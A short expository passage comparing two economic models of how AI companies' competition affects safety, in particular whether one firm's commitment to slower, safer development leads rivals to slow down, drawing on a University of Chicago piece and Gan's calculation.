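The two models differ somewhat on what a single careful company can achieve. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's main calculation, rivals slow down only partly, and one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. He adds that the rivals' response depends on how the market rewards the winner, so under different rewards they might not slow down at all.
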